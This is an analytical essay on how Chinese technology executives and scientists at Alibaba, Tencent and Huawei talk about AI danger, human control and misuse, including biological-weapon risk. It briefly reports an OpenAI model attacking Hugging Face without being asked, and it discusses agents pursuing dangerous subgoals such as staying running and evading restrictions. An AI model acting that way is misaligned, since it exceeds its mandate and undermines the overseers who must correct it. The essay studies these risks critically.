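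If all human thinking counts as 1, machines now do less than 0.03, and Wu expects them to do 1,000. Dividing 1,000 by 0.03 gives about 33,000. The 99.9% figure is the same forecast expressed as a share, since 1,000 out of 1,001 is 99.9%. In Alibaba's own press release, Media OutReach Newswire's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), Wu talks about the volume of machine thinking, which makes sense. Yicai Global instead quotes him as saying that machines' share of thinking could grow tens of thousands of times, which is impossible because a share of 3% can grow only 33-fold before it reaches 100%.

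A 33,000-fold increase is about fifteen doublings. In 2025 Wu said that the world's use of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was doubling every two to three months. If machine thinking grew at that rate, it would reach his figure in two and a half to four years, though growth that fast would probably run into shortages of chips and electricity well before then. Reports of the speech give no target date.

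The 3% figure is much harder to check. *阿里的蒸汽机时代* (版面之外, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, points out that Alibaba has not explained how it measures thinking and that nobody can convert the figure directly into tokens. It treats the figure as a strategic assumption about the size of the market. It also compares Wu's unit with horsepower, which James Watt used to explain steam engines to customers who knew what a horse could do.

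The figure for physical work is roughly right if it refers to energy. A fit labourer can do about 0.6 kilowatt-hours of work in a day. A billion people doing that on 250 days a year would supply 150 billion kilowatt-hours. The world's electric motors use something like 15 trillion a year, a hundred times as much, not counting the engines in cars, ships and aircraft. So machines do at least 99% of the world's physical work, and 99.9% is plausible if fewer people do heavy labour.

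A crane driver, though, supplies almost none of the force that lifts a load and makes all the decisions about where it goes. People could safely hand over nearly all physical work because they kept the thinking that directs it. Wu expects them to hand over nearly all of that thinking too, so a great deal depends on what the remaining 0.1% includes. People might still be in charge if they chose the goals and could stop the machines. But even if they spent the whole 0.1% on supervision, they would have only one minute for every 16 hours and 40 minutes of machine thinking.

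### Steam engines and agents

Jack Ma, Alibaba's best-known founder, compared AI with steam engines before Wu did, at the first WAIC in September 2018. According to a collection of speeches from the conference, *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享* (2018), Ma said that "machine intelligence" would be a better Chinese name for AI than "artificial intelligence". Steam engines had freed people's muscles without imitating them, he argued, and machines would likewise have to think in their own way. Eight years later Wu spoke of an "age of machine intelligence" and said that steam engines had been more than artificial muscle. They were first used to pump water and weave cloth, he said, and engines later made trains, aircraft and rockets possible. Similarly, he said, the products that will define the new age do not exist yet, and today's AI programming tools are like the electric light of 1882.

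This is a reasonable forecast of demand. Cheap power created uses nobody had planned, and cheap thinking may do the same. Wu's best example is rare diseases. 网易's *阿里CEO最新判断：思考不再是人类的特权* (2026) illustrates it with progeria, which makes children age far too fast. Only a few hundred patients are recorded worldwide, so a company that develops a treatment may never recover its costs. If expert thinking became cheap enough, huge numbers of AI agents could work on such diseases for years. That would do enormous good, but it would not obviously require an AI that redesigns itself without people, since researchers could set the agents' goals and check each treatment in trials.

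The analogy fails on control. An AI agent has to decide how to reach the goal it has been given, and in doing so it sets itself smaller goals, whereas an engine only turns the shaft connected to it and can't notice that the operator is about to switch it off. In Wu's own example, one person asks for a spaceship to Mars, and agents decide how to divide the job into ten million or more subtasks. Reading a one-minute description of each would take a full-time employee more than 80 years.

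Some of those smaller goals could be dangerous even if the original request was harmless. Almost any task is easier for an AI that keeps running, has more computing power and can get past restrictions. Nobody had asked the OpenAI model to attack Hugging Face, for example. A steam engine doesn't pose this risk because it has no goals.

Wu could reply that other AI systems will do most of the checking, which may be the only practical way to supervise so much work. People would then rely on AI systems to check whether AI is under control, so they would need good reasons to trust the systems doing the checking. An AI that keeps retraining itself makes that trust harder to establish, because past tests were done on an earlier version of the model.

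Steam also spread slowly. The commentary on Wu's speech cites estimates by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that Britain's steam power grew from about 5,000 horsepower in 1760 to 2.06 million in 1870. It doubled every thirteen years on average, compared with every two or three months for tokens, according to Wu. Even at that pace, boiler explosions killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century before inspections and safety codes made them rare. Society had several generations to learn from those accidents, and each explosion was over in seconds.

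### Does stronger AI make people stronger?

Wu ended the 2026 speech by saying, "The more powerful AI becomes, the more powerful humans become." He wanted machines to do the heavy work, leaving time, creativity and the appreciation of beauty to people.

Stronger AI makes people stronger only if it does what they want. A company with brilliant employees is stronger than one with mediocre employees, as long as they work for the company. If they pursue their own plans instead, their brilliance becomes a problem for the owners. Wu assumes that AI will do what people want, but this is uncertain for a system that surpasses people and rewrites itself.

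The claim is also vague about which people AI strengthens. If AI strengthens whoever uses it, it strengthens fraudsters and hackers as well as doctors. This matters especially for Alibaba because it releases many of its models as open weights. 李 reports that people have downloaded Qwen models three billion times and made more than 300,000 variants. In 2025 Wu presented this openness as a way for Qwen to become the "Android" of AI, and said nothing about users with bad intentions.

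Workers would also gain unevenly. The 网易 article repeats a comparison with photography, which pushed painters towards Impressionism and abstract art instead of replacing them. Painting did survive as an art, but many people who had made a living from small portraits lost their customers to photographers. Horses fared even worse with steam, since the commentary on Wu's steam engine notes that they disappeared from factories and only horsepower remained, as a unit. Wu's unit compares machines with people, much as Watt's compared them with the horses they were about to replace.

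One line in the reports of the speech uses a term from AI safety. 李 reports Wu as saying that a clever enough brain is not sufficient, and that AI also needs to understand sounds, images, expressions and gestures, and to align with human culture, taste and values. The Chinese verb for "align", *duiqi* (对齐), is the one researchers use for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. But the passage introduces Alibaba's new speech, image and video models, so "values" here probably has more to do with making products that feel natural. The line may not be Wu's, since 锌产业 attributes the remark about the clever brain to Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on the Qwen language models. Wu may have said more about control in 2026 than the press reports include.

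### Belief or a sales pitch?

The 2025 speech surprised people who follow Chinese technology. Afra Wang (2025), in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, called it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. She describes a "faith gap" in China, where people in the industry constantly talk about AGI without believing in it, and treat technology as a tool rather than a force with its own direction. Big companies had also avoided grand visions since the government's crackdown after Jack Ma criticised regulators in 2020. Wang saw Wu, a reserved engineer who rarely speaks in public, as breaking that silence. She also noted that he borrowed heavily from Silicon Valley.

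Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was less surprised. She told NBC News, in *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), that it was wrong to say China cared only about applications, because some of its researchers and parts of its government had long been interested in AGI and superintelligence. But she said the interest had mainly been among smaller companies such as DeepSeek. Her view is consistent with Wang's if Alibaba's size was what was new. NBC News goes too far in calling Alibaba the first established Chinese technology giant to invoke AGI explicitly, since Robin Li had discussed in Paris in May 2024 when AGI would arrive, but the claim is more plausible for ASI.

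Other observers considered the speech an advertisement. Irene Zhang, an editor at the newsletter ChinaTalk, told NBC News that Wu's vision was "directly based on Alibaba's business model". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that "in reality, they're selling cloud services". There is plenty in the speech to support this view. Wu said that AI models would replace today's operating systems and run on enormous "super AI clouds", and that the world might have room for only five or six of these. Alibaba intended to own one. Its Hong Kong shares rose by more than 9% during trading that day, to their highest level in almost four years.

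ChinaTalk's introduction to *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* (2025), a reprint of Wang's essay, says that Wu seemed sincere in his 2025 speech but that investors' enthusiasm for AI spending and cloud growth probably explains the change of tone better. The two explanations are compatible, and Wu's conduct suggests that he believes at least part of what he said. He had already told investors in February 2025 that AGI was Alibaba's main goal, and a year and a half later the company was running experiments in self-improvement. His public emphasis has since moved towards sales. Beijing Business Today's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026) contrasts the superintelligence of the 2025 speech with the 2026 message that intelligence is becoming a commodity supplied on a large scale.

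Wu's silence about danger is easier to explain if he was mainly making a sales pitch. But if he sincerely expects a machine that surpasses people and improves itself, one of the most important questions is whether people could still correct it, and a few optimistic sentences don't answer it adequately. NBC News wrote that Elon Musk or Dario Amodei of the American AI company Anthropic might have given the same speech. That fairly describes the speech's tone, but both men have also warned publicly that AI could be catastrophic.

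### Jack Ma and Joe Tsai

Jack Ma was optimistic for a different reason than Wu. He thought machines would always lack something that people have. Fishwick (2017), in *Jack Ma*, took the message "Humans have wisdom, machines have intelligence" from Ma's speech at a technology fair in Wuxi, where he reassured sceptics that people would still have a role.

Ma defended this view against Musk at WAIC in Shanghai in August 2019, two weeks before he retired as Alibaba's chairman. Musk argued that computers were already cleverer than people in many ways and would leave them far behind. Ma said he did not see AI as a threat. He pointed out that people had invented computers and said he had never seen a computer invent a person. He expected AI to shorten the working week to about twelve hours.

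Ma's argument about invention was weak even then. People invent things they later struggle to control, including financial markets and computer viruses, and a machine doesn't need to invent a human to outwit one. The argument looks weaker now that Alibaba's own model can improve its training data and redesign part of a chip. Ma was confident because he believed there was a limit to what machines could do. Wu is also confident, but he doesn't believe in that limit.

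Ma came closer to stating a condition in April 2025, when he told staff at Alibaba's cloud division that AI should serve people and free them, rather than replace them. That is a sound principle, but it doesn't include a way to make sure AI follows it.

Joe Tsai, who became chairman in 2023, talks about AI more like an investor. At the 2026 Apsara Conference he said that the task was to guide AI "from technological breakthroughs toward value creation". In his best-known warning, at an HSBC conference in Hong Kong in March 2025, he said he was beginning to see a bubble in data centres, particularly in the United States, where companies were building them without knowing who would use them. A month earlier, Alibaba had announced a three-year plan to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure. Wu's thousandfold forecast counters Tsai's worry, because if machine thinking can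 still grow tens of thousands of times, Alibaba will find customers for every data centre it can build.

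## What do Pony Ma and Tencent's chief AI scientist say about control and misuse?

Pony Ma named specific misuses of AI as early as 2018, but has since talked about its risks mostly in terms of society and fairness. Tencent's most alarming warning came from its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu. In remarks reported on 9 November 2026, Yao said AI would soon be good enough at biology to raise the risk of biological weapons and new pandemics. That same week, Ma and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, discussed AI with staff as a matter of life and death for businesses.

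### Fraud, trade disputes and "huge pain"

At the first WAIC, in September 2018, Ma said AI would bring unprecedented challenges. *Tencent's Pony Ma Calls For New AI Safeguards at Global Industry Forum*, by the Yicai reporter Xu (2018), gives two examples of misuse from the speech: people in China had already used AI to spread computer viruses more discreetly, and AI could help fraudsters target their victims. Ma proposed changing traditional security methods in response.

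Ma was right about fraud, as criminals now use AI to imitate the voices and faces of people their victims trust. He also had a commercial reason to care, because a fraudster can find a victim and collect the money on WeChat. But in the same speech he described a plan that relied on AI to link WeChat's billion users to devices and services through tens or even hundreds of billions of connections. A virus could attack any of those connections, so security would have to improve quickly to keep up.

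Ma also called for global cooperation, though mainly to help the industry grow. He expected American breakthroughs and China's many uses for AI to complement each other.

By the next WAIC, in August 2019, cooperation had become Ma's main theme. The United States had restricted sales to Huawei three months earlier. *AI Needs Global Control, Geopolitical Spats Must Be Overcome* (Qiu, 2019) quotes Ma as saying that separating industries and technologies "will harm the long-term interests of the entire human race". The "global control" in the headline refers to countries agreeing on rules, not to whether AI would obey people.

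Shared rules would help against the misuse he had described a year earlier, because viruses and fraudsters cross borders easily. But such rules may not depend on open trade in technology, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons while trading little with each other. Tencent had a research laboratory in Seattle and stood to lose from a break between the United States and China, whether or not that break made AI more dangerous.

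Ma also wanted the industry to adopt a code of ethical self-discipline. Such a code might restrain companies that care about their reputation, but the criminals in his 2018 speech would have no reason to follow it.

Pony Ma gave his gloomiest warning in 2023, in the preface to Tencent's second annual report on its social projects. He wrote that AI might raise human well-being to a new stage but "could also inflict huge pain" through a process of radical change, according to Dao Insights' *Tencent chief warns of “huge pain” ahead as AI advances*. In the quoted words, he doesn't say who would suffer. Since he blamed the process of change, he probably meant lost jobs and failing businesses rather than machines that disobey. If so, he was more worried than Robin Li, who had said in May 2023 that large models would not reduce the number of jobs.

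Dao Insights adds that China's other technology leaders had been quiet about the dangers of AI. This overlooks Li's warning about loss of control, also from May.

Ma's remedy was that technology must be "people-centred" and rest on broad consensus and collaboration. This is so general that hardly anyone would disagree, and it is hard to tell whether a company is following it. To address the pain of rapid change, Ma would have to say who should support the people it hurts, or how to slow it down. Tencent was moving slowly at the time. Lau had said in March that the company would "try to do it right rather than do it in a rush", and its Hunyuan model was still in internal testing when Ma's preface came out.

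### "People first, AI for good"

In August 2026 a talk attributed to Ma appeared online under the slogan "people first, AI for good" (以人为本，AI向善). On 7 August the news site ifeng (凤凰网) carried an article about it in a section for outside contributors' own posts. According to the article, an independent social media account had made the internal speech public. The article quotes nobody from Tencent confirming that the speech is real.

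The text could plausibly be a Tencent document. It is polished, promotes the company's products at length, and has a slogan that updates "tech for good", which Tencent has used for years. But the article's introduction credits Ma with remarks that do not appear in what it calls the full text, such as that he takes part in almost every important product meeting for WorkBuddy. Either the text is incomplete or the introduction includes material from elsewhere.

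Most of the talk is about fairness. Ma looks forward to an age of AGI, which he does not define, in which the great majority of people have ability, dignity and plenty, and the most vulnerable get a chance too. He argues that a society where only 1,000 people can use AI well will not produce much innovation. If 100 million or a billion people use it and give feedback, he expects society to keep improving. He gives modest examples: WeChat now amplifies the sound frequencies that people with hearing loss struggle to make out, and farmers ask Tencent's Yuanbao chatbot for advice about crops.

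Ma calls AI safety "invisible infrastructure". He says that Tencent will not compromise on respect for users' privacy and safety, and that hidden risks can come from biased algorithms, flawed data or improper use. He compares the company's precautions to building a road, which needs guardrails and warning signs as well as a solid surface.

Safety in this talk therefore means protecting the people who use Tencent's products. Guardrails suit that purpose because most users are trying to use the products properly. They are less useful against fraudsters, who misuse the products deliberately. The published text doesn't address loss of control, in which an AI system stops responding to the people operating it.

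The omission matters more because Ma wants ordinary WeChat users to be able to create vast numbers of agents with their own personalities and long-term memories. If each of WeChat's 1.45 billion accounts had six, there would be more agents than people on Earth. Even if every agent were private and unbiased, someone would need a way to notice when large numbers of them were doing something nobody wanted, and to stop them. If the speech is genuine, Ma may have covered this in a part that did not leak.

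Wide access also makes AI easier to misuse. The upward spiral depends on huge numbers of people finding new uses for AI, and some of those uses will be criminal. For most products the benefits probably far outweigh that harm, because a scam hurts a limited number of people and the company can close the scammer's account, but the balance is different if a single user could cause a pandemic.

### Yao Shunyu's warning about biology

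Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, has been Tencent's chief AI scientist since December 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’*. He leads development of the Hunyuan models. When he spoke at Tencent's cloud conference in June 2026, the main question was whether the company had fallen behind. Deng (2026), in *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*, reports that he compared AI's current stage to personal computers in the 1970s. He also said that China should build a long-term organisation based on AGI (财经网, *腾讯首席AI科学家姚顺雨：AI将走向多元而非单一路径*, 2026) and that he had joined Tencent mainly because its leaders were honest about what they did badly.

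Five months later, Yao talked about catastrophe at a science symposium. BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026) has a detailed account of his remarks, but BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so its English quotations may not be his exact words. According to the headline, Yao said that AI will soon master biology. The article quotes him more cautiously, as saying that AI's abilities in hacking and biology will reach a threshold where they can cause real harm. He expected the same progress to speed up drug discovery. He said that all Chinese AI companies, and all companies that release open-source models, must take these dangers very seriously.

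The article also quotes the Japanese science-fiction writer Taiyo Fujii, who compares today's talk of an AI threat to the prophecies of Nostradamus because the people warning of it give neither a time nor a cause. This is a fair complaint about some warnings, but Yao did give a cause. He was vaguer about timing, though researchers can check whether AI is approaching the threshold by testing how much biology each new model knows and how well it can apply that knowledge.

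Yao thought AI's biological abilities might be more complex to manage than its hacking abilities. BigGo Finance doesn't give his reasons, but there are good ones. A software company can fix a flaw and send customers the update within days, whereas a vaccine against a new disease takes months at best, and then billions of people may need it. It is also hard to remove dangerous knowledge from a model without making it worse at medicine, because understanding how a disease harms people is part of learning to cure it.

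This makes his defence of open models less convincing. American companies such as Anthropic argue that the most advanced models must stay closed to prevent serious harm. Yao replied that China's open approach can help strengthen defences. He has a point about computer security, because thousands of organisations can use an open model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Open release also lets outside scientists look for dangers the developer missed. But defence against a pandemic depends on vaccine factories, hospitals and disease monitoring, which grow much more slowly than the number of people who can download a model. Users can also retrain an open model to undo some of its safeguards.

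Yao said the gap between Chinese and American models is not large, and gave this as a reason for caution across the industry. If the best closed models are close to a dangerous level in biology, open Chinese models will not be far behind, and their makers will soon have to decide whether to keep releasing them. In this account, Yao did not say what result would make Tencent keep a model closed.

For now, Tencent considers the danger remote in its own products. It released Hy4 that month and announced plans to publish the model's weights and a system card within days (Tencent, 2026). According to BigGo Finance, the company says Hy4 is far below the high-risk level because the model cannot turn basic biological knowledge into practical instructions.

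However, Tencent is trying to build AI that can do more in the laboratory. Yao described plans for an "autonomous science lab" that would run complex experiments from start to finish. Such a system would need to turn knowledge into working procedures, which Tencent says Hy4 cannot do. The company has also presented a research AI called Hyra 2.0 and publicly released models for proteins and molecules, as WATTBA's *Tencent laat AI zelf gereedschap bouwen voor eiwitonderzoek en wiskunde* (2026) reported on 3 November. These tools could do a lot of good, and a company can limit what its own laboratory will make. But if an open model gains the ability to turn knowledge into working procedures, Tencent's reason for calling Hy4 safe will not apply to that model.

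### A matter of life and death

Tencent's executives meet staff once a year at an event called LinkTime. In 2026 it took place on the company's 28th birthday, 11 November, two days after BigGo Finance reported Yao's warning. After rumours about the meeting spread, Tencent published its own notes on 16 November, which DoNews reprinted in full.

The notes say that nations which fell behind in the Industrial Revolution took a beating, and that anyone who does not embrace the "intelligence revolution" will be overthrown. They call this a question of life and death. They also say that a wave is already swallowing one hill after another, so nobody should sit admiring the view. 21st Century Business Herald attributes the wave passage to Ma, but Tencent's notes do not name the executive who said it.

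The remedy was to reorganise the company so that half the people in each core business would defend it and the other half would use AI to pursue new opportunities, in small teams with fewer managers. Some readers concluded that Tencent was about to dismiss half its workforce. Its public relations director, Zhang Jun, called that "a complete misunderstanding and rumor", according to Yicai Global's *Companies Must Embrace AI or Risk Being Left Behind, Tencent Execs Say*. But according to the notes, Tencent may not need so many management positions, managers who only pass on messages are obstacles, and staff should turn anxiety into excitement. Ma had worried in 2023 about the pain of radical change, but Tencent was now asking its employees to go through such change quickly.

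The executives discussed safety in a few sentences at the start of the part about investment. They acknowledged that everyone was now concerned about whether AI would be safe. They answered that AI must benefit humanity, people must control it, and it must strengthen human creativity.

The second principle is clearer than most Chinese corporate language on the subject. The notes use the phrase *you ren kongzhi* (由人控制), "controlled by people", rather than *kekong*, which could refer to domestic chips or to censorship. So Tencent's leaders have publicly accepted that people must stay in control of AI, although the notes don't describe how the company would keep that control or what it would do if it began to lose it.

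The notes give these principles as the reason Tencent invests heavily in AI. Robin Li argued similarly in 2023 that a country must get to the card table before it can influence the rules. Tencent's spending would make the world safer if its AI replaced something more dangerous, or if the company spent part of the money on safety methods that others could use. Otherwise the spending adds another powerful system to the race. The notes also give a purely commercial reason, that a company which does not invest now may never get another chance to take part.

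Another claim in the notes is that the world needs diverse AI to make AI safe. This is true of some dangers. If everyone relied on one model, a single fault could affect everyone at once, and the company that owned it would have enormous power. Different models can also check each other's work.

Diversity among developers makes the danger Yao described worse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will give it. Suppose ten companies each release a model powerful enough to help, and each has a 5% chance of failing to block such requests. If the failures are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one model will help, compared with 5% if there were only one company. Having more developers makes people safer from this kind of misuse only if they all keep to a high standard.

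The notes also include a warning to staff that people who need everything explained before they start will miss their chance. This is ordinary advice about a reorganisation, and it would be unfair to read it as an instruction to skip safety tests. But Lau's message in 2023 was to get things right rather than rush, which would have given more support to an engineer who wanted to delay a release.

Biology does not appear in the notes, but it may have come up at the meeting. Although Yicai Global calls the document a transcript, Tencent describes it as notes containing only the substance.

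### Why did the warning come from Yao?

Ma answers to shareholders, officials and more than a billion users, so it is natural for him to talk about what AI will do to society. Yao builds the models and can better judge what the next one may be able to do. But their jobs don't fully explain the difference in what they say, since Ma was quite specific about viruses and fraud in 2018.

AI has improved enormously since 2018, when a warning about biology would have sounded far-fetched. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, warned that the company's future models would carry a higher risk of helping people develop biological weapons (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*). He expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk category. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025) explains that the worry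 was about people with relatively little scientific knowledge. Yao's warning came 17 months later. A delay would make sense if Chinese models reach each level of ability after American ones, but Yao might also have brought the concern with him from OpenAI.

Scores from the same biology tests on several generations of Hunyuan models would help show which explanation is right. If the scores rose steeply shortly before he spoke, Tencent's own models probably alarmed him. If they stayed low, he was more likely thinking of American models and where the technology was heading. Tencent says Hy4 is far below the high-risk level, which points towards the second explanation.

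Other Chinese scientists have also been franker than the founders. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told the state-organised World Internet Conference that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, according to Reuters' *Future Bright for AI, Dark for Humanity* (2025). His example shows that a Chinese scientist could speak bleakly in public without having worked at OpenAI. It would be useful to know whether Yao talked about biological weapons before he joined Tencent, and whether his colleagues who have never worked abroad do now.

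Officials had made control and misuse easier to raise. By mid-September 2026, Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the risks that American researchers were warning about, including AI escaping human control, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). On 15 September, a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assessed the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons. In the reply that Yicai published, spokesman Guo Jiakun discussed preventing misuse and loss of control, and cited a new edition of China's AI safety framework, but did not mention biology.

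China's ambassador for disarmament, Li Chijiang, was more direct in October, telling the United Nations that combining AI with biological and chemical technology was making terrorist attacks easier, according to BigGo Finance. Then, about a week before Yao's warning was reported, the World Internet Conference presented a safety report that Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba had helped to draft. The report warned that AI was getting better at tasks such as designing microbes and viruses that cause disease.

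So Yao was not breaking a taboo, but he probably wasn't just following the official line. He singled out open-source companies, including his own, and judged biology harder to manage than hacking. Neither point appears in the official statements reported here. If executives at several companies began using the same phrases within a few weeks, and dropped them when officials did, that would be stronger evidence of official influence.

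The LinkTime meeting is a rough comparison, because the models and the official line were the same that week and only the speakers and the audience differed. Tencent's leaders promised human control in general terms and told their staff to hurry. This suggests the speaker matters a good deal, though executives trying to motivate employees have little reason to bring up pandemics. A journalist could learn more by asking Ma whether he agrees with his chief scientist, and whether Tencent would keep a model closed if it crossed the threshold Yao described.

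## What do Ren Zhengfei and Eric Xu of Huawei say about AI danger?

Tencent's chief AI scientist warned in November 2026 that AI would soon be good enough at hacking and biology to do real harm. Less than two months earlier, Eric Xu of Huawei said that people in China might not yet feel the dangers American labs were describing and that China should go faster. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, has been reassuring audiences about AI for much longer. He thinks the most frightening changes are decades away and that governments should deal with the nearer ones.

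### The atomic bomb at Davos

On 21 January 2020 Ren shared a stage at the World Economic Forum in Davos with Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian who writes about how technology may change humans. The session was about averting a "tech war". A transcript of the broadcast, CGTN's *Live* (2020), covers all 26 minutes.

Ren said people had once worried about textile machines, but the worry disappeared as industrial society developed. When he was six or seven, he said, the whole world was afraid of atom bombs, but in the long run atomic energy and radiation had brought enormous benefits, for instance in medicine. He thought AI was less damaging than an atom bomb and that people should not exaggerate its danger. He said Huawei worked on "weak AI", systems for particular jobs such as driving or mining, with clear boundaries on where they could operate.

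Harari drew a different lesson from the bomb. He said the Cold War had shown that even enemies can agree on rules once they recognise a common threat. But everyone knew that an all-out nuclear war would have no winner, whereas many people believe, with some reason, that a country can win an AI arms race. The danger from AI is also less obvious. Harari concluded that the temptation to race was much stronger with AI.

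Ren was right that the same science can kill and cure. But the fear of nuclear weapons, which he thought excessive, pushed governments into test bans, inspections and direct lines between leaders, and so helped bring about the history he found comforting. Luck also helped. In 1983 a Soviet officer correctly guessed that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was false.

The comparison also makes AI look easier to manage than it is. A hospital's radiation machine can't become a bomb, and a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and fairly hard to hide. The same capable AI model might help to design a drug and to attack a computer network, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

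Ren's claim that AI was less dangerous than the atomic bomb depended on weak AI having boundaries. That was a fair description of most systems in January 2020, but it doesn't fit the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so his reason for not worrying no longer applies to the most advanced systems.

Harari's account of the Cold War is a little too optimistic. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building bombs even though they knew nobody could win, and the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads by the mid-1980s. The treaties that limited them worked partly because satellites could count missile silos and bombers. Satellites can't count AI models, but the computers that train the largest ones are harder to hide. Huawei is deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips. Liao Heng, chief scientist of its chip subsidiary HiSilicon, says the size of such clusters depends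 partly on how much electricity the grid can deliver to one site. If governments ever want to verify an agreement on AI, they will probably start with clusters like the ones Huawei sells.

Ren seemed to accept Harari's call for rules on what researchers may and may not study. This is a larger concession than it sounds, because a rule against studying something applies before anyone has built it. He was less thoughtful about autonomous weapons. Harari had used them as an example of an arms race, in which each side believes it is good, distrusts the other, and so builds something it would rather not have. Ren said he was no military expert, but that if everybody could produce armed robots, they would be like sticks and no longer weapons. This argument is weak because rifles are also common and still kill people.

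Harari worried most about what he called hacking human beings, in which a company or government collects enough data about people to predict and manipulate their choices. The moderator asked Ren whether Huawei had reached that stage. Ren said he could not rule out such a future, and then talked about remote-controlled mines.

### Thirty years away

Ren has kept bringing up Harari, including in an October 2024 conversation with winners and coaches from the International Collegiate Programming Contest, which Huawei supports. According to the translated transcript in Geopolitechs' *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei*, Ren said he did not understand AI and found Harari's books too advanced, then asked, "If AI can recreate itself, what will happen to humanity?" He said he did not know, but believed it would not happen in the next 30 years.

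This is the closest Ren comes to discussing loss of control in these talks. He gave no reason for the 30 years, and he has underestimated the speed of AI before. At Davos he had said that AI could not grow very rapidly in China because Chinese schools still trained engineers for the industrial age. Less than two years after the 2024 talk, Alibaba's Qwen model was improving its own training data. That is far short of recreating itself, but 28 years of Ren's forecast remain. Even if he is right, the students he was addressing would be about 50 when it happened, so they might want to start preparing earlier.

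In June 2025 Ren gave the People's Daily a front-page interview. Schneider (2025), in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*, translates him as saying that AI might be humanity's last technological revolution, except perhaps for nuclear fusion, and that there was "no need to worry". He was talking about China's chances rather than AI danger. He went straight on to say that China had many advantages, and when the reporters asked which, he named its young people, electricity supply and communications networks. He mentioned China's electricity supply and networks again in August 2026, in a meeting with the state power company Huaneng that Hong Kong China News Agency reported.

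Ren's phrase "last technological revolution" has a more alarming precedent. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Ren expected the revolution to take decades or centuries and attached no such condition.

Ren met the programming contestants again in Shanghai on 14 November 2025, and Huawei published English minutes, *A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus* (2025). The first questioner asked which problems people had to overcome with AI. Ren said that what happens after 2045 was a subject for sociologists and anthropologists such as Harari, and that the next 10 to 20 years were a subject for visionaries and top scientists. Huawei, he said, concentrated on the next three to five years. His examples from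 that period were a 1% gain in blast furnace efficiency and a 0.1% gain in coal-sorting precision.

Planning five years ahead is reasonable, but a company that sells the equipment for building advanced AI affects what happens in 20 years, whether or not it studies that future. The minutes cover 18 questions, and Ren doesn't mention misuse or AI escaping human control in any of his answers.

A coach from a Beijing university asked Ren how long AGI would take and what young people should study if it replaced many jobs. Ren did not give a date. He said the United States was exploring AGI and ASI to work out what it means to be human and where society is going, while China was studying practical uses that create value, such as safer cities, better health care, and unmanned mines and cement works.

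Robin Li drew a similar contrast in his interview with TIME that month. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) partly supports it, arguing that Chinese developers compete on other kinds of progress because of both industrial constraints and Beijing's priorities. So the practical focus comes partly from having fewer good chips. The contrast was already too simple in November 2025, because Eddie Wu had announced a roadmap to superintelligence two months earlier. It did not even fit Huawei by September 2026, when Xu said the company had opened up its technology for connecting chips because the whole industry needed to work together to take AI towards AGI.

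Ren said AI had cut the workload of software engineers by about 30%, and that the figure might reach 60% to 70%. He suggested giving laid-off workers vouchers for retraining and turning empty schools and factories into training centres. He also said China was not automating faster because it needed to keep society stable. An unofficial translation, Geopolitechs' *Huawei boss Ren Zhengfei’s Latest Remarks on AGI, Quantum, Talent, Compute*, gives the same explanation. Ren therefore accepts that a country may hold back a useful technology while it works out how to protect people from the effects. He applied this principle to the use of AI and not to its development, but if unemployment is a good enough reason to slow down, losing control of AI ought to be one too.

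He took a different approach to quantum computers, which may one day break the encryption that protects much of the internet. He said Huawei would cross that bridge when it came to it. Waiting is risky even for encryption, because a spy can store encrypted messages today and read them once quantum computers can decrypt them. Xu's answer about AI ten months later showed a somewhat similar attitude.

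### Xu answers the Americans

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for coordinated controls on the most advanced AI models and a slower pace of development. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed it and Elon Musk agreed. The Chinese technology site IT之家 considered this a rare moment of agreement between fierce competitors. But three days later Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, said that the industry needed no new safety laws and that safety and speed did not conflict. He also said that nobody in China talked about AI doom.

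A reporter asked Xu about the American calls on 17 September at a press roundtable during Huawei Connect in Shanghai. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks* (2026) calls him the rotating chairman, but Wang Tao (David Wang) still held that post and gave the main speech that day, as 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) reports. Huawei published a digest of the roundtable on 5 October, so the company evidently stands by what he said.

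In the Chinese digest, Xu says that nearly all Chinese models are open source, so everyone can see how advanced they are. The main American developers have more computing power, he says, and perhaps only they know how advanced their models are. He says people in China may not strongly feel the risks that the Americans feel. In his view, China still has to move faster, and when it can really feel those risks, it may see things as the leading American developers do. He adds that he has always believed in both developing AI and managing its risks, and that AI should turn towards good (向善, the phrase in Tencent's slogan) and not evil.

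The English version is more provocative. Reuters quotes Xu as saying that Chinese developers may need to speed up "to the level that they could also feel the risks", which makes it sound as if they should go faster in order to meet the danger. In the Chinese text, China has to hurry anyway and will meet the danger on the way. The Chinese version is easier to defend, but Huawei may have tidied it, since it published the text after the English quotations had been reported worldwide. In both versions, Xu wants China to speed up now and respond to the risks once it feels them.

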